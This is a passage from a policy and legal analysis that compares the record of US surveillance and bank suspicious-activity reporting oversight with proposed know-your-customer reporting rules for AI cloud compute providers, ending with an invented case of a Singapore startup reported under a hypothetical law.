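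| Body | Access | Freedom to publish | Power to compel | Security of office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | Classified records, but no subpoena power of its own | A duty to publish, after agencies check for secrets | None | Six-year terms; dismissals stand for now |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, and subpoenas for companies | Reports to Congress and, in part, the public | None | President can dismiss them after notice |
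| GAO | Broad, but weak for foreign intelligence | Reports to Congress and usually the public | None | 15-year term; only Congress can remove its head |
| British judicial commissioners | Warrant applications and inspections | Annual report, which the prime minister can edit for secrets | Can refuse warrants | Removal generally needs both houses of Parliament |

### If the president can dismiss the cloud reviewer

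The PCLOB could do little about cloud reporting even with all five members, because its mandate covers counterterrorism and the present rules on data centers are export controls. If Congress created a similar board to review what BIS does with customers' names, and the president could dismiss its members at will, six-year terms and party balance would protect the board only as long as the president respected them.

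The staff of such a board could keep their access to BIS's files if the law gave that access to the office, rather than to its members, and allowed work to continue without a quorum. The law could also require staff to publish figures every year, such as how many customers' names BIS holds and how often it has shared them. However, an administration can ignore a publishing deadline, as the unreleased surveillance court opinion of March 2026 shows.

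When the PCLOB loses its quorum, it has to stop much of its work, but the agencies carry on. Congress could better protect the reviewing board by forbidding BIS to share customers' names with agencies outside export enforcement unless the board had a quorum and had approved the arrangement. After *Slaughter*, the power to approve would probably count as executive power, so the president could still dismiss the members, but BIS would then have to stop sharing the names until the Senate confirmed replacements.

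The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules as possible responses to *Slaughter*, but warns that they can slow an agency or stop it from acting. Senators who disliked the sharing could block it by refusing to confirm any board members. A president with a friendly Senate could also fill the board with people who approve everything.

The GAO would remain a check outside the president's control. It would keep its right to see BIS's confidential files no matter how many board seats were empty.

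## Companies that report on their customers in secret

Companies could also act as a check on the agencies that receive their customers' data, since they can sometimes refuse to hand it over. But they have rarely acted as one, because cooperating usually costs less than fighting and the law often forbids them to tell their customers.

### From telegrams to immunity

In September 1975 Britt Snider, a lawyer on the Church committee's staff, questioned the retired NSA official Louis Tordella about Project SHAMROCK, the agency's collection of international telegrams. According to Eoyang's *Beyond Privacy and Security*, Tordella said that a courier carried reels of tape from New York to NSA headquarters every day. The telegraph companies took no payment and cooperated out of patriotism. The attorney general had assured them that this was legal, but they were worried enough to ask for immunity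 from prosecution.

FISA gave companies a reason to insist on a court order. A company that helped with surveillance without one could owe each affected person $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages. After 60 days of illegal surveillance, one customer could claim $6,000, and a million customers could together claim $6 billion. Eoyang, a former staff member of the House Intelligence Committee, argues that Congress had made the companies gatekeepers between the government and their customers.

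After September 11, several phone companies helped with President Bush's secret surveillance program without a court order, although Qwest reportedly refused. Once the program became public, customers filed dozens of lawsuits. Eoyang puts the industry's possible liability at hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies could not properly defend themselves because the government kept the program's details secret.

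The lawsuits changed how companies behaved before any court ruled on them. In 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told legislators that because of the pending cases, companies might not cooperate promptly without a court order. This is good evidence that the threat of liability worked as Congress had intended in 1978.

In July 2008 Congress removed that threat for the earlier surveillance. The law that created Section 702 required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the government had assured the company in writing that the president had authorized the program and officials considered it lawful. Judges could check whether evidence supported the certification, but they did not have to decide whether the program was legal. Representative Anna Eshoo wanted them to at least ask whether the companies had reasonably believed the assurances. Supporters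 of immunity replied that the companies had acted in good faith under great pressure and that the government would need their help again.

The supporters were right that it is unfair to sue a company that cannot defend itself without revealing secrets, but a judge could have read the assurances in private. As it was, a company that had insisted on a court order ended up no better off than one that had not.

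### Yahoo's challenge

In November 2007 the government sent Yahoo directives under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the surveillance violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The surveillance court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began handing over data in May while it appealed.

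The appeals court let Yahoo argue on behalf of its customers, who could not appear themselves. But in August it ruled that the government needed no warrant to gather foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believed to be abroad, and that the government's safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. Yahoo's lawyers could not see all the procedures that contained those safeguards.

The judges also accepted the government's assurance that it did not keep a database of messages collected incidentally from Americans. Yahoo had no way to check this. The government may have meant only that it had no separate database for Americans, but agencies later searched Section 702 data for Americans' messages thousands of times.

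The court published its opinion in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. Yahoo could not publicly discuss its part in the case until 2013.

### Gag orders and published ranges

The FBI has also made secret demands of companies without Yahoo's expensive lawyers. In 2004 it sent Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, a letter demanding a customer's records and forbidding him to tell anyone. No judge had approved the letter. Merrill sued under the name John Doe and could not identify himself until 2010. The last restrictions on what he could say about the letter ended in 2015, nine years after the FBI had stopped asking for the records.

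The risk that a target will switch services justifies a gag order during an active investigation, but much less so years later. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 made it easier for companies to go to court to challenge the gag orders that come with national security letters, and led the FBI to review old gag orders.

After the Snowden disclosures, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many orders they received, to show that they were not giving the NSA everything. In January 2014 the government agreed to let them publish ranges, and Congress put a version of that deal into the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The narrowest range covers 100 numbers and applies to a yearly total of all kinds of national security orders, so a company with three orders and one with 98 both report "0–99." Twitter sued to publish exact numbers, but a federal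 appeals court ruled for the government in 2023 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Officials argue that exact figures on surveillance orders would show foreign spies which services the government watches. This argument is stronger for a small provider than for Google. A bigger problem with the figures is that the number of orders gives little indication of how much data they collect. One order under Section 215 took nearly all of a phone company's call records, but would still have counted as a single order.

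### How a bank reports a customer

Unlike phone companies under a surveillance order, banks must decide for themselves whom to report. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash three times in one week. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid that report is a crime, so the bank's software flags the account. An employee reviews the account's history and compares the deposits with what a restaurant of that size might earn.

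If the deposits still look suspicious, the bank writes a suspicious activity report, which names the customer and explains the suspicion. It normally has 30 days to send the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Banks generally must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and money transmitters must generally report those of $2,000 or more. The bank doesn't need proof of a crime, and the deposits may simply reflect a good week of business.

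A bank that reports suspicious deposits is not allowed to tell the customer, because a guilty customer could move the money, destroy records or threaten the employee who noticed the deposits. Secrecy also stops an unproven suspicion from spreading. But an innocent customer cannot correct the report, and if the bank later closes the account, its employees cannot give the report as a reason.

Banks have good reason to report too much, because the law protects them from customers' lawsuits when they file and regulators can fine them when they don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report costs $200 in staff time and missing a real criminal would cost the bank $2 million. Filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a crime is above one in 10,000. The economist Előd Takáts compared the result to crying wolf, because high fines produce so many reports that investigators struggle to find the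 important ones.

Banks have reason to fear regulators. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that regulators had cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised each year for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, though few of the violations involved serious weaknesses in a bank's program. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties, nearly all of it on TD Bank. In October 2025 regulators told banks that they don't have to document each decision not to file a report, which should reduce the pressure a little.

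Nobody knows how many reports are defensive, because the public can't read them. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports. These showed that large banks had protected themselves by reporting customers and then kept moving those customers' money, sometimes for years.

### Who searches the reports, and whether they help

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. About 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies could use FinCEN's search tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches.

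Federal agencies with "integrated access" ran another 61.38 million searches, or 96 percent of the total. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) explains that this is a new name for bulk access, in which an agency gets a full copy of the data to use in its own systems. As of 2019, 11 agencies had such copies, and about 35,000 people had access to them. With so many searches, a lot of them were probably automatic checks, similar to the NSA's alert list.

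The reports help some investigators. In the GAO's survey for 2020, more than 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used them. The IRS (2026) reported that its criminal investigators had searched the data in 94 percent of their cases, but searching is routine and may find nothing useful. A better measure is the share of their investigations that began with a bank report, usually one about suspicious activity. That share was 11.7 percent for investigations opened in fiscal 2025.

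The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the same 11.7 percent as evidence that the system works badly. These investigators have recently opened only about 2,700 cases a year, so bank reports started roughly 300 of them, although 11.7 percent seems a respectable share for a single source of leads. Comparing the benefit with 4.8 million reports would require adding other agencies' cases, and GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that no complete government-wide data on outcomes exist. The Justice Department was building a database that might have helped, but it closed the program responsible in 2025.

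FinCEN says that 91 percent of the users it surveyed found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. GAO warned that only 2 to 10 percent of users had answered earlier surveys, so the results may not represent the rest. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), law enforcement agencies mostly do not record how they use the reports banks file, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped.

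GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's own system to open only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. That threshold would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports.

A fixed compute threshold would become outdated much faster. The November export rule's limit equals about 758 H200 chips, but only about 379 chips that are twice as fast. Unless BIS raises the limit, it will cover more and more ordinary customers.

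### When bank data finds new uses

Function creep happens when an organization collects information for one purpose and gradually starts using it for others. Unlike the NSA's forbidden searches, each new use may be legal and even sensible.

Some of the growth in bank reporting happened openly. The Patriot Act, passed after September 11, added intelligence work against international terrorism to the purposes of the 1970 law. Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act also lets investigators ask thousands of banks at once whether a suspect has an account. The provision covered money laundering from the start, so Congress had approved its use beyond terrorism cases, which made up only 58 of the 1,065 requests in fiscal 2025.

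Changing what a word means can have a similar effect without a vote. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to treat drug cartels as terrorist organizations, and FinCEN then supported the order by organizing meetings with banks and police on cartel finances. Powers that Congress granted against groups like al-Qaeda now apply to drug dealers. The Treasury's case for this is easy to understand, since fentanyl kills many more Americans than terrorists do.

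FinCEN also studied 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 that it linked to human smuggling. Money services businesses, which many immigrants use to send wages home, had filed about 97 percent of them. Smuggling is a serious crime, and investigating it is a proper use of the reports. But they could also help officials find migrants who had only paid a smuggler. Nothing in FinCEN's study shows that they have been used that way.

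The most serious allegation came from inside the Treasury in 2017, when FinCEN employees accused the department's intelligence office of illegally searching Americans' financial records. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Office of Intelligence and Analysis' Authorities and Actions* (2018) examined the office's authority, and BuzzFeed News, which had first reported the allegations, wrote that the audit had cleared the intelligence office's officials of repeated violations. That finding deserves considerable weight because the inspector general had access to the records. Still, two offices in the same department had disagreed about who could search the data, and the people whose records it contained did not know about the dispute.

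Critics have a stronger example from the weeks after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. In 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee reported that Bank of America had given the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards around Washington at the time of the attack. An FBI official testified that he had the list withdrawn because it came with no allegation of a crime. The subcommittee also found that FinCEN had given banks material suggesting that they search payment messages for words such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP". FinCEN describes the exchange program as voluntary, and officials had good reason to fear more violence before the inauguration. But no judge had to approve the searches, and searching for a candidate's name would mostly find that candidate's supporters.

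Poor records make mission creep harder to notice. The inspector general's 2026 audit found that FinCEN could not explain why it had begun giving agencies full copies of the data. FinCEN had not reviewed whether the agencies still needed the copies, and its public privacy notice didn't mention the practice. One bank regulator had a copy for more than a decade without a written agreement, according to FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit*. None of this proves that anyone misused the copies. FinCEN agreed to fix the problems and says it will reassess each agency's access every five years.

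### *Miller*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

The government can collect so much from banks without a warrant partly because of the third-party doctrine, under which people lose most of their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating untaxed whiskey in Georgia had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from his banks, which did not tell him. The Supreme Court held that no search of Miller had taken place, because he had taken the risk that the banks would share what he had shown them. Three years later, *Smith v. Maryland* applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials, and the surveillance court relied on *Smith* when it defended the phone-records program in 2013.

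In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a week or more of location records from a phone company. The Court reasoned that these records reveal far more about a person's life than a deposit slip does, and that people do not really choose to share them, since it is hard to live without a phone and the phone creates the records automatically.

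The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to find out from Google which phones were near the bank. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of a user's location history was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. It also compared the location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

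*Chatrie* did not overrule *Miller*. The majority still distinguished bank records from location history, so a customer's name and chip count probably remain unprotected by the Fourth Amendment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, attacked the whole doctrine, asking whether Americans really expect no privacy in records held by their banks, doctors and technology companies.

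Compute records can reveal an AI developer's progress and business plans, but these are far less personal than the visits to doctors and churches that worried the Court. The developer's code and training data have a much stronger claim to protection, at least if the developer is American, since foreigners abroad generally have no Fourth Amendment rights.

### Usage figures, judgments and content

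Before *Chatrie*, Lu's note *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025) similarly separated objective usage figures from a provider's subjective assessments of its customers and from access to what customers store. The table adds the nearest equivalent in banking.

| What the government wants | Example | Nearest bank equivalent | Lu's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective usage figures | Name, payment, chips rented and dates | Report of a cash deposit over $10,000 | Probably lawful |
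| Subjective assessment | Whether a model could help hackers | Suspicious activity report | Could face stricter First Amendment review |
| Access to content | Training data or encrypted code | Opening a safe-deposit box | May be an unconstitutional search; forced decryption is probably compelled speech |

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts are lenient about requirements to disclose plain, undisputed facts if the burden is reasonable. A provider can report that a customer used 1,000 chips for a month without expressing an opinion. To decide that a model could be used maliciously, however, the provider has to guess at the customer's purpose and the model's abilities, and customers can encrypt their work to hide it from the provider.

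Banks have made subjective judgments in every suspicious activity report for decades, so courts might see a cloud provider's report on a customer as equally routine. But a bank can see the transaction it is judging, whereas a cloud provider might have to accuse a customer based on little more than how much electricity the customer's computing uses.

Lu's Fourth Amendment argument depends partly on who does the searching. The amendment restricts the government, so a company that looks through files for its own reasons can usually give the government what it finds. Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse images they discover but doesn't require them to search for any. Several appeals courts have therefore held that platforms that choose to search are not acting as government agents. Lu thinks the January 2024 cloud proposal was similar because it would have required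 providers to report only training runs they knew about.

A legal duty can gradually turn into a duty to search. The ownership records that data centers need under the November export rule are probably safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge. But if BIS later decided that proper checks included inspecting customers' programs, providers would look much more like government agents, and *Chatrie* would strengthen the customers' case.

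The compelled-speech objection to decryption is legally less certain. Apple raised it in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a shooter's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Judges also disagree about when code is expression and when it is a tool. Lu recommends limiting reports to usage figures and transaction records, but admits that regulators would then learn less about what a model can do.

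### When the provider is also a rival

Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete with some of their cloud customers, whereas a bank rarely competes with the restaurants that deposit money there. The three companies rent computing power to AI developers and also sell their own AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both rent from Google, and their models compete with Google's Gemini. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

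A cloud provider could learn more about a rival from customer checks than from usage records, such as who the rival's investors are, what it plans to train and when it will need more chips. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. Reporting rules would also give providers a legal reason to ask for such information, including from customers that are not their partners.

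The provider also decides whom to report. It might examine a competitor more strictly, or delay the competitor's order for chips while the checks continue. It might be too lenient with a developer it partly owns, since a report could damage its investment. Either bias would be hard to prove, because people can honestly disagree about what counts as suspicious.

This risk is easy to exaggerate. Large developers can negotiate confidentiality terms or move to another provider, and a cloud company that abused its customers' secrets would lose business. There appears to be no public case of a provider using compliance information against a rival. Small developers have less protection, especially when chips are scarce.

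Copying the bank rules in full would make the conflict worse. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must have reported a customer in good faith to be immune from that customer's lawsuit. If the Singapore startup's data center in Malaysia belonged to a company with its own AI model, that company could report the startup to slow it down. If courts did not require good faith, the startup could not win a lawsuit even if it proved the motive. It would probably never learn of the report anyway if the company, like a bank, were banned from telling customers about reports.

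## How far the comparison with surveillance holds

The record of surveillance oversight is a useful warning for cloud reporting only if the two systems share whatever caused the failures. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Overseers who get their facts only from the agency they oversee tend to defer to it.
2. Secrecy shuts out the people who could give the overseers other facts.
3. The overseers of cloud reporting would depend on BIS in the same way, and secrecy would shut out the same kinds of people.

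If these claims are true, cloud reporting will probably fail in ways similar to surveillance oversight unless its designers prevent it. The surveillance court's two refusals in early 2025 are consistent with this argument, since overseers who tend to defer can still sometimes refuse.

### How the overseers learned of errors

Defenders of the system point out that it caught and corrected serious errors. In *Trends and Predictions in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Kris (2016) wrote that the court and Congress had dealt with the NSA's compliance problems, and he didn't expect those problems to cause major changes when Section 702 next came up for renewal. The January 2018 renewal did leave the program mostly intact. But eight months after his paper appeared, the government admitted that NSA analysts had been breaking the rules adopted in 2011.

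The way the errors came to light also fits the premise better than the defenders suggest. The misuse of the alert list and the omissions about Carter Page came out because somebody looked beyond what the agency had told the court. The bundled messages of 2011 are a better example for the defenders, because the government reported the problem voluntarily.

BIS has fewer overseers who would ask such questions. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read the bureau's files, but would first have to decide that customers' names justified an investigation.

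### "Can we?" and "Should we?"

Overseers with all the facts might still ask too narrow a question. In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, Schlanger (2014) argued that the NSA and its overseers asked whether a program was legal and rarely whether it was a good idea. Schlanger, a law professor who had run the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, called this approach "intelligence legalism." Under it, surveillance rules have the status of law, courts enforce some of them, and lawyers gain a lot of influence. Schlanger considered the approach a real improvement on the lawlessness before 1978 but thought it gave too little weight to liberty.

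FISA requires the NSA to limit what it does with Americans' information, but only as far as this is consistent with the need for foreign intelligence, so even a small intelligence need overrides a large loss of privacy. In Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, Schlanger wrote that hundreds of people spent most of their working days on compliance and oversight, but that of more than a dozen offices, only the PCLOB and a small new one at the NSA were working on policy.

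Schlanger also thought that court review made political reform harder, because officials could cite the judges' approval as proof that a program was both legal and wise. When the PCLOB declined to call Section 702 illegal in 2014, its other criticisms got little attention. *Foreword*, Shane's introduction to a symposium on the NSA, quotes the comedian John Oliver's similar point that nobody was saying the president had broken any laws, just that "it's a little bit weird you didn't have to."

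Commentators disagreed about this picture of a rule-following agency. A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend each other's work, agreed that the NSA was deeply committed to legal compliance. But a reply to Schlanger in Just Security argued that the agency had not followed the rules since September 11 and had used legal arguments as a smokescreen for other goals. The record contains some evidence for both views. The NSA's claim that the court's limits covered only "archived" phone records looks like a smokescreen, but the FBI's accidental searches seem to have been made by people who meant to comply and had bad software.

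Schlanger's criticism applies easily to export controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring lists of remote users in January 2026, it estimated that its new licensing policy would add 28.3 hours of paperwork. It did not estimate how the lists would affect the people and companies named on them. An auditor could later confirm that BIS had obtained every name lawfully without asking whether BIS needed the names.

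Schlanger proposed in Democracy Journal's *Infiltrate the NSA* that agencies employ more people who care about civil liberties and give them more power, so that someone would ask the missing question. *Beyond Intelligence Legalism* (2015) explains that Schlanger wanted such people throughout the agencies as well as in separate "Offices of Goodness", which often have only vague powers. This might help at BIS, where one skeptical official could have asked in a drafting meeting what the lists were for. But insiders work for the people they are supposed to question, and an administration that finds them annoying can reassign them.

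### What secrecy protects, and from whom

Secrecy also protects investigations and trade secrets, such as a developer's order for next year's chips. But these two reasons justify keeping files from different people. Trade secrets need protection from the public and from rivals, but a customer can safely read a file about its own business. An investigation may have to stay hidden from the customer for some months, but a judge or an auditor with the right clearance can still read the file. If officials apply both reasons to every document, very few people can read any of the files.

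Some evidence suggests that outsiders can influence agencies when they know what the agencies are doing. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews a book by Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, that describes two cases in which public criticism led agencies to change their plans for using AI. Patel adds that the surveillance court's published opinions have taught the public a lot about programs that were once entirely hidden. The government can evidently release more than it usually says it can.

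Deeks mainly argues that AI makes the old problem of secrecy worse. Even experts often can't explain why an AI system produced a particular result. When an agency uses such a system in secret, overseers face a black box inside another black box. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train it. Legislators may not learn that an intelligence report relied on AI, so they won't know which failures to investigate.

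Deeks writes about the government's own use of AI, not its records on companies that develop AI. The two subjects would overlap if BIS used an AI model to pick suspicious customers out of thousands of files. If the model flagged the Singapore startup, an official might defer to the model and an auditor to the official, even though nobody could say what the startup had done to look suspicious.

Deeks also doubts that Congress will provide close oversight, because both parties regard AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China. This concern applies directly to cloud reporting, because the current rules largely target Chinese companies and legislators would gain few votes by defending the privacy of a data center's Chinese customers.

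### Three ways cloud customers may be better off

Most large cloud customers are companies with lawyers and lobbyists, which surveillance targets usually lack. Companies with these resources recently defeated a BIS rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, as Morrison Foerster recounts.

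Technology companies also had some influence after the Snowden disclosures. According to Kris, Microsoft pressed for reforms partly because European competitors were benefiting from the belief that American surveillance could not reach them. Rascoff (2016) argues that pressure from technology companies and allied governments led the president to supervise intelligence more broadly, taking into account the economic and diplomatic harm it could do.

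But in these cases the companies were fighting a published rule that threatened their sales and a leaked program that was driving customers away. A list of remote users that nobody knows about doesn't threaten sales or drive customers away. Patel also thinks AI companies are unlikely to restrain national security agencies, because the companies promote AI to them so eagerly. The largest customers can probably protect their own interests, but their lobbying may do little for smaller customers.

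Cloud usage totals reveal much less than the messages collected under Section 702, which is the best reason to expect cloud reporting to do less harm. But this difference doesn't make overseers any better informed, and they may even pay less attention because a list of chip counts sounds harmless.

The files could also contain more than totals. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim suggested that providers might collect the birth dates, home addresses and government identification numbers of a customer's owners and key staff. Heim and colleagues noted that some measurements of how chips are running could expose details of a customer's data. Foreign customers may also see little difference between the two systems because, according to Heim and colleagues, the US government used FISA in 2022 to order Microsoft, a leading cloud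 provider, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

The third advantage is that BIS publishes its export rules and invites comments. The comments often come too late to stop a rule from taking effect, and published rules can still confuse people. After the 2025 announcement about the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether an older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS published guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that it did. The answer took a year, but it was public, which is much better than the secret interpretation of "relevant" in Section 215.

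So the third premise is only partly true. Cloud customers can usually read the main rules and complain about them, and some have powerful allies. But neither they nor anyone who might help them can see what BIS does with their names after it receives them.

### Five customers or five thousand

How well the comparison works also depends on how many customers the reports cover. Egan and Heim expected their original threshold to capture only a handful of models. With so few customers, even a published total can give away a secret. Suppose two developers exceed the threshold in a year, and BIS publishes only their combined use, 9 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ can work out its rival's figure:

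9 × 10²⁶ − 5 × 10²⁶ = 4 × 10²⁶

With five customers, one that subtracts its own figure from the total learns only the sum of the other four. But if the total jumps in a year when one customer is known to be training a large model, competitors can make a good guess at that customer's share. Broad ranges like those companies use to report surveillance orders don't help, since a count of five customers would appear as "0–99" every year.

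Surveillance agencies can usually publish how many people they target without identifying any of them. The NSA's count, for example, is almost 350,000. A count of a small group of cloud customers might reveal who they are, so BIS could instead publish figures about its own conduct, such as how often employees opened a customer's file or sent one to another agency.

In other ways a small group is easier to protect. Each customer would know that it was over the threshold and therefore in the files. An auditor could read every file in a week, and all five customers could afford good lawyers. These conditions would make the failures of bulk surveillance unlikely. The remaining danger is that an official might favor one developer and leak a rival's plans, which would require improper access to only one file.

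A lower threshold creates nearly the opposite problem. Egan and Heim expected that better algorithms might make a lower threshold necessary, because developers would need less compute to build the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. To keep catching the same models, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall within five years to:

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴

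That threshold is only slightly above the most computation a customer could do by renting 1,000 H200 chips for 30 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the rental would cost $1.8 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If officials then cut the threshold by another factor of ten, the rules would cover a university group that rented about 120 chips for a month.

Egan and Heim opposed monitoring the compute of all AI models, arguing that it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. But officials would have a reason to keep lowering the compute threshold for know-your-customer rules, because developers can split a large training run into small jobs that fall below it. Heim and colleagues suggested that information about use below the threshold could help identify people who do this. Investigators can't tell in advance which small jobs belong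 together, so they may want records of all of them. The US government once used almost the same reasoning to argue that everyone's phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations.

With 5,000 customers, the comparison with surveillance becomes much closer. Most of the people in the files would be under no suspicion, and few could pay a lawyer to find out what BIS knew about them. Auditors would have to rely on samples, and BIS would probably search the files automatically. BIS could again publish totals safely, but the public could learn little from them about how it had treated any one customer.

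The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might not have to study the effect on small firms before lowering a threshold. The Regulatory Flexibility Act normally requires agencies to prepare such a study when they propose a rule, but BIS did not prepare one in January 2026 because its exemption from public comment also exempted it from this requirement.

### Which lessons transfer

Most of the protections in surveillance law, including the limits on FBI searches and the proposed warrant requirement, are for Americans. The customers whom cloud companies must name under the current export rules are mostly foreign, and many are ordinary businesses. Rules that protected only Americans would therefore leave out almost everyone in the files, unless Congress extended reporting to American developers.

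The table sorts the main lessons by how well they would work for cloud reporting.

| Lesson from surveillance | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Record every search and have outsiders audit the records | Fully | A misused name leaves a trace only in the agency's computers, whatever kind of data it is |
| Protect reviewers from dismissal | Fully | The president controls BIS as well as the NSA |
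| Ask whether a program is worth its cost | Fully | A lawful list of names can still be unnecessary |
| Publish legal interpretations | Partly | The main rules are public already; private letters to companies are the gap |
| Appoint someone to argue the other side | Partly | Many customers could speak for themselves if BIS told them about the case |
| Publish yearly statistics | Partly | Counts of official searches are safe, but usage totals can expose a small group |
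| Require a warrant for each target | Not for routine reports | A threshold selects customers by size, without any suspicion to show a judge |
| Give special protection to Americans | Not at all under current rules | Most of the customers named are foreign |

### Should there be a register at all?

Some critics would reject all these repairs and argue that nobody should build a central register of compute, because it will eventually serve whoever controls it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways this could happen. Leading AI companies could capture the regulator and use it against smaller competitors, officials could suppress academic and open-source research, and authoritarian governments could abuse their control over access to chips.

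The critics have some historical support. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. They had answered the census under a legal promise that their answers would stay confidential.

Many decentralists also object to the concentration of compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organizations that control compute also decide what gets built and how people evaluate it. A register might strengthen those organizations, since they can easily pay for the paperwork.

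Decentralists have begun working on technical alternatives. Large training runs normally need big data centers because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a way to divide training into smaller tasks that can run on consumer hardware, each with its own local goal. If networks of small participants could train powerful models this way, they might not need a cloud provider, which would leave no provider to report them.

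That would create its own dangers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training spread across several data centers from training that relies on contributions from volunteers. They accept that decentralized AI could reduce harmful concentrations of power and protect privacy, but warn that these methods also make large training runs harder to detect and shut down, and help dangerous capabilities spread. (Egan also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for customer checks.) A cloud provider can cut off a customer who is building a tool for cyberattacks more easily than anyone can cut off thousands of home computers in dozens of countries.

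A government that could no longer get information from cloud providers might start watching internet traffic and private machines for signs of AI training, which would be far more intrusive than keeping a list of large customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold those in charge accountable and contest their decisions.

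The record suggests that officials will sooner or later find new uses for a large collection of names, and that the legal limits may fail in an emergency. The claim that every register will be captured is too strong, because Congress restored the confidentiality of the census in 1947 and ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

There is good reason to spread out the customer records even if the chips stay where they are. If cloud providers kept most of these records themselves, as phone companies have done with call records since 2015, officials would have much less to search or share. But officials would also find it harder to spot a developer who divided a training run among several providers.

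## Safeguards for cloud reporting, followed through one case

Suppose the Singapore startup has rented its 900 H200 chips in Malaysia, and Congress has passed a general law on cloud reporting. Both the case and the law are invented. The law requires data centers that use American chips to report every customer whose chips total more than 12 million TPP, the threshold in the November export rule. The startup's chips total about 14.2 million TPP, so the data center's operator reports the startup to BIS on March 2. On March 16 an analyst searches the file. In April another agency asks for a copy, and on May 4 BIS orders the operator to cut the startup off.

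The startup has done nothing wrong. One of its investors has the same name as an executive in Shenzhen, and BIS believes they are the same person.

### The operator's report

The operator starts collecting information before the startup crosses the threshold. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim suggested warning levels at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that providers can finish their checks in time. In this case, those levels would be 379 and 607 H200s. The operator will also have files on some customers who reach a warning level but never cross the threshold, and the invented law leaves those files with the operator.

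The report could also contain too much information. Egan and Heim's list of possible signs of a high-risk customer includes unclear funding, directors who currently work with research institutions in a "country of concern," and large flows of data to or from such a country. If the startup's founder also teaches in Beijing, the startup might match all of these, and an operator worried about fines would mention every one.

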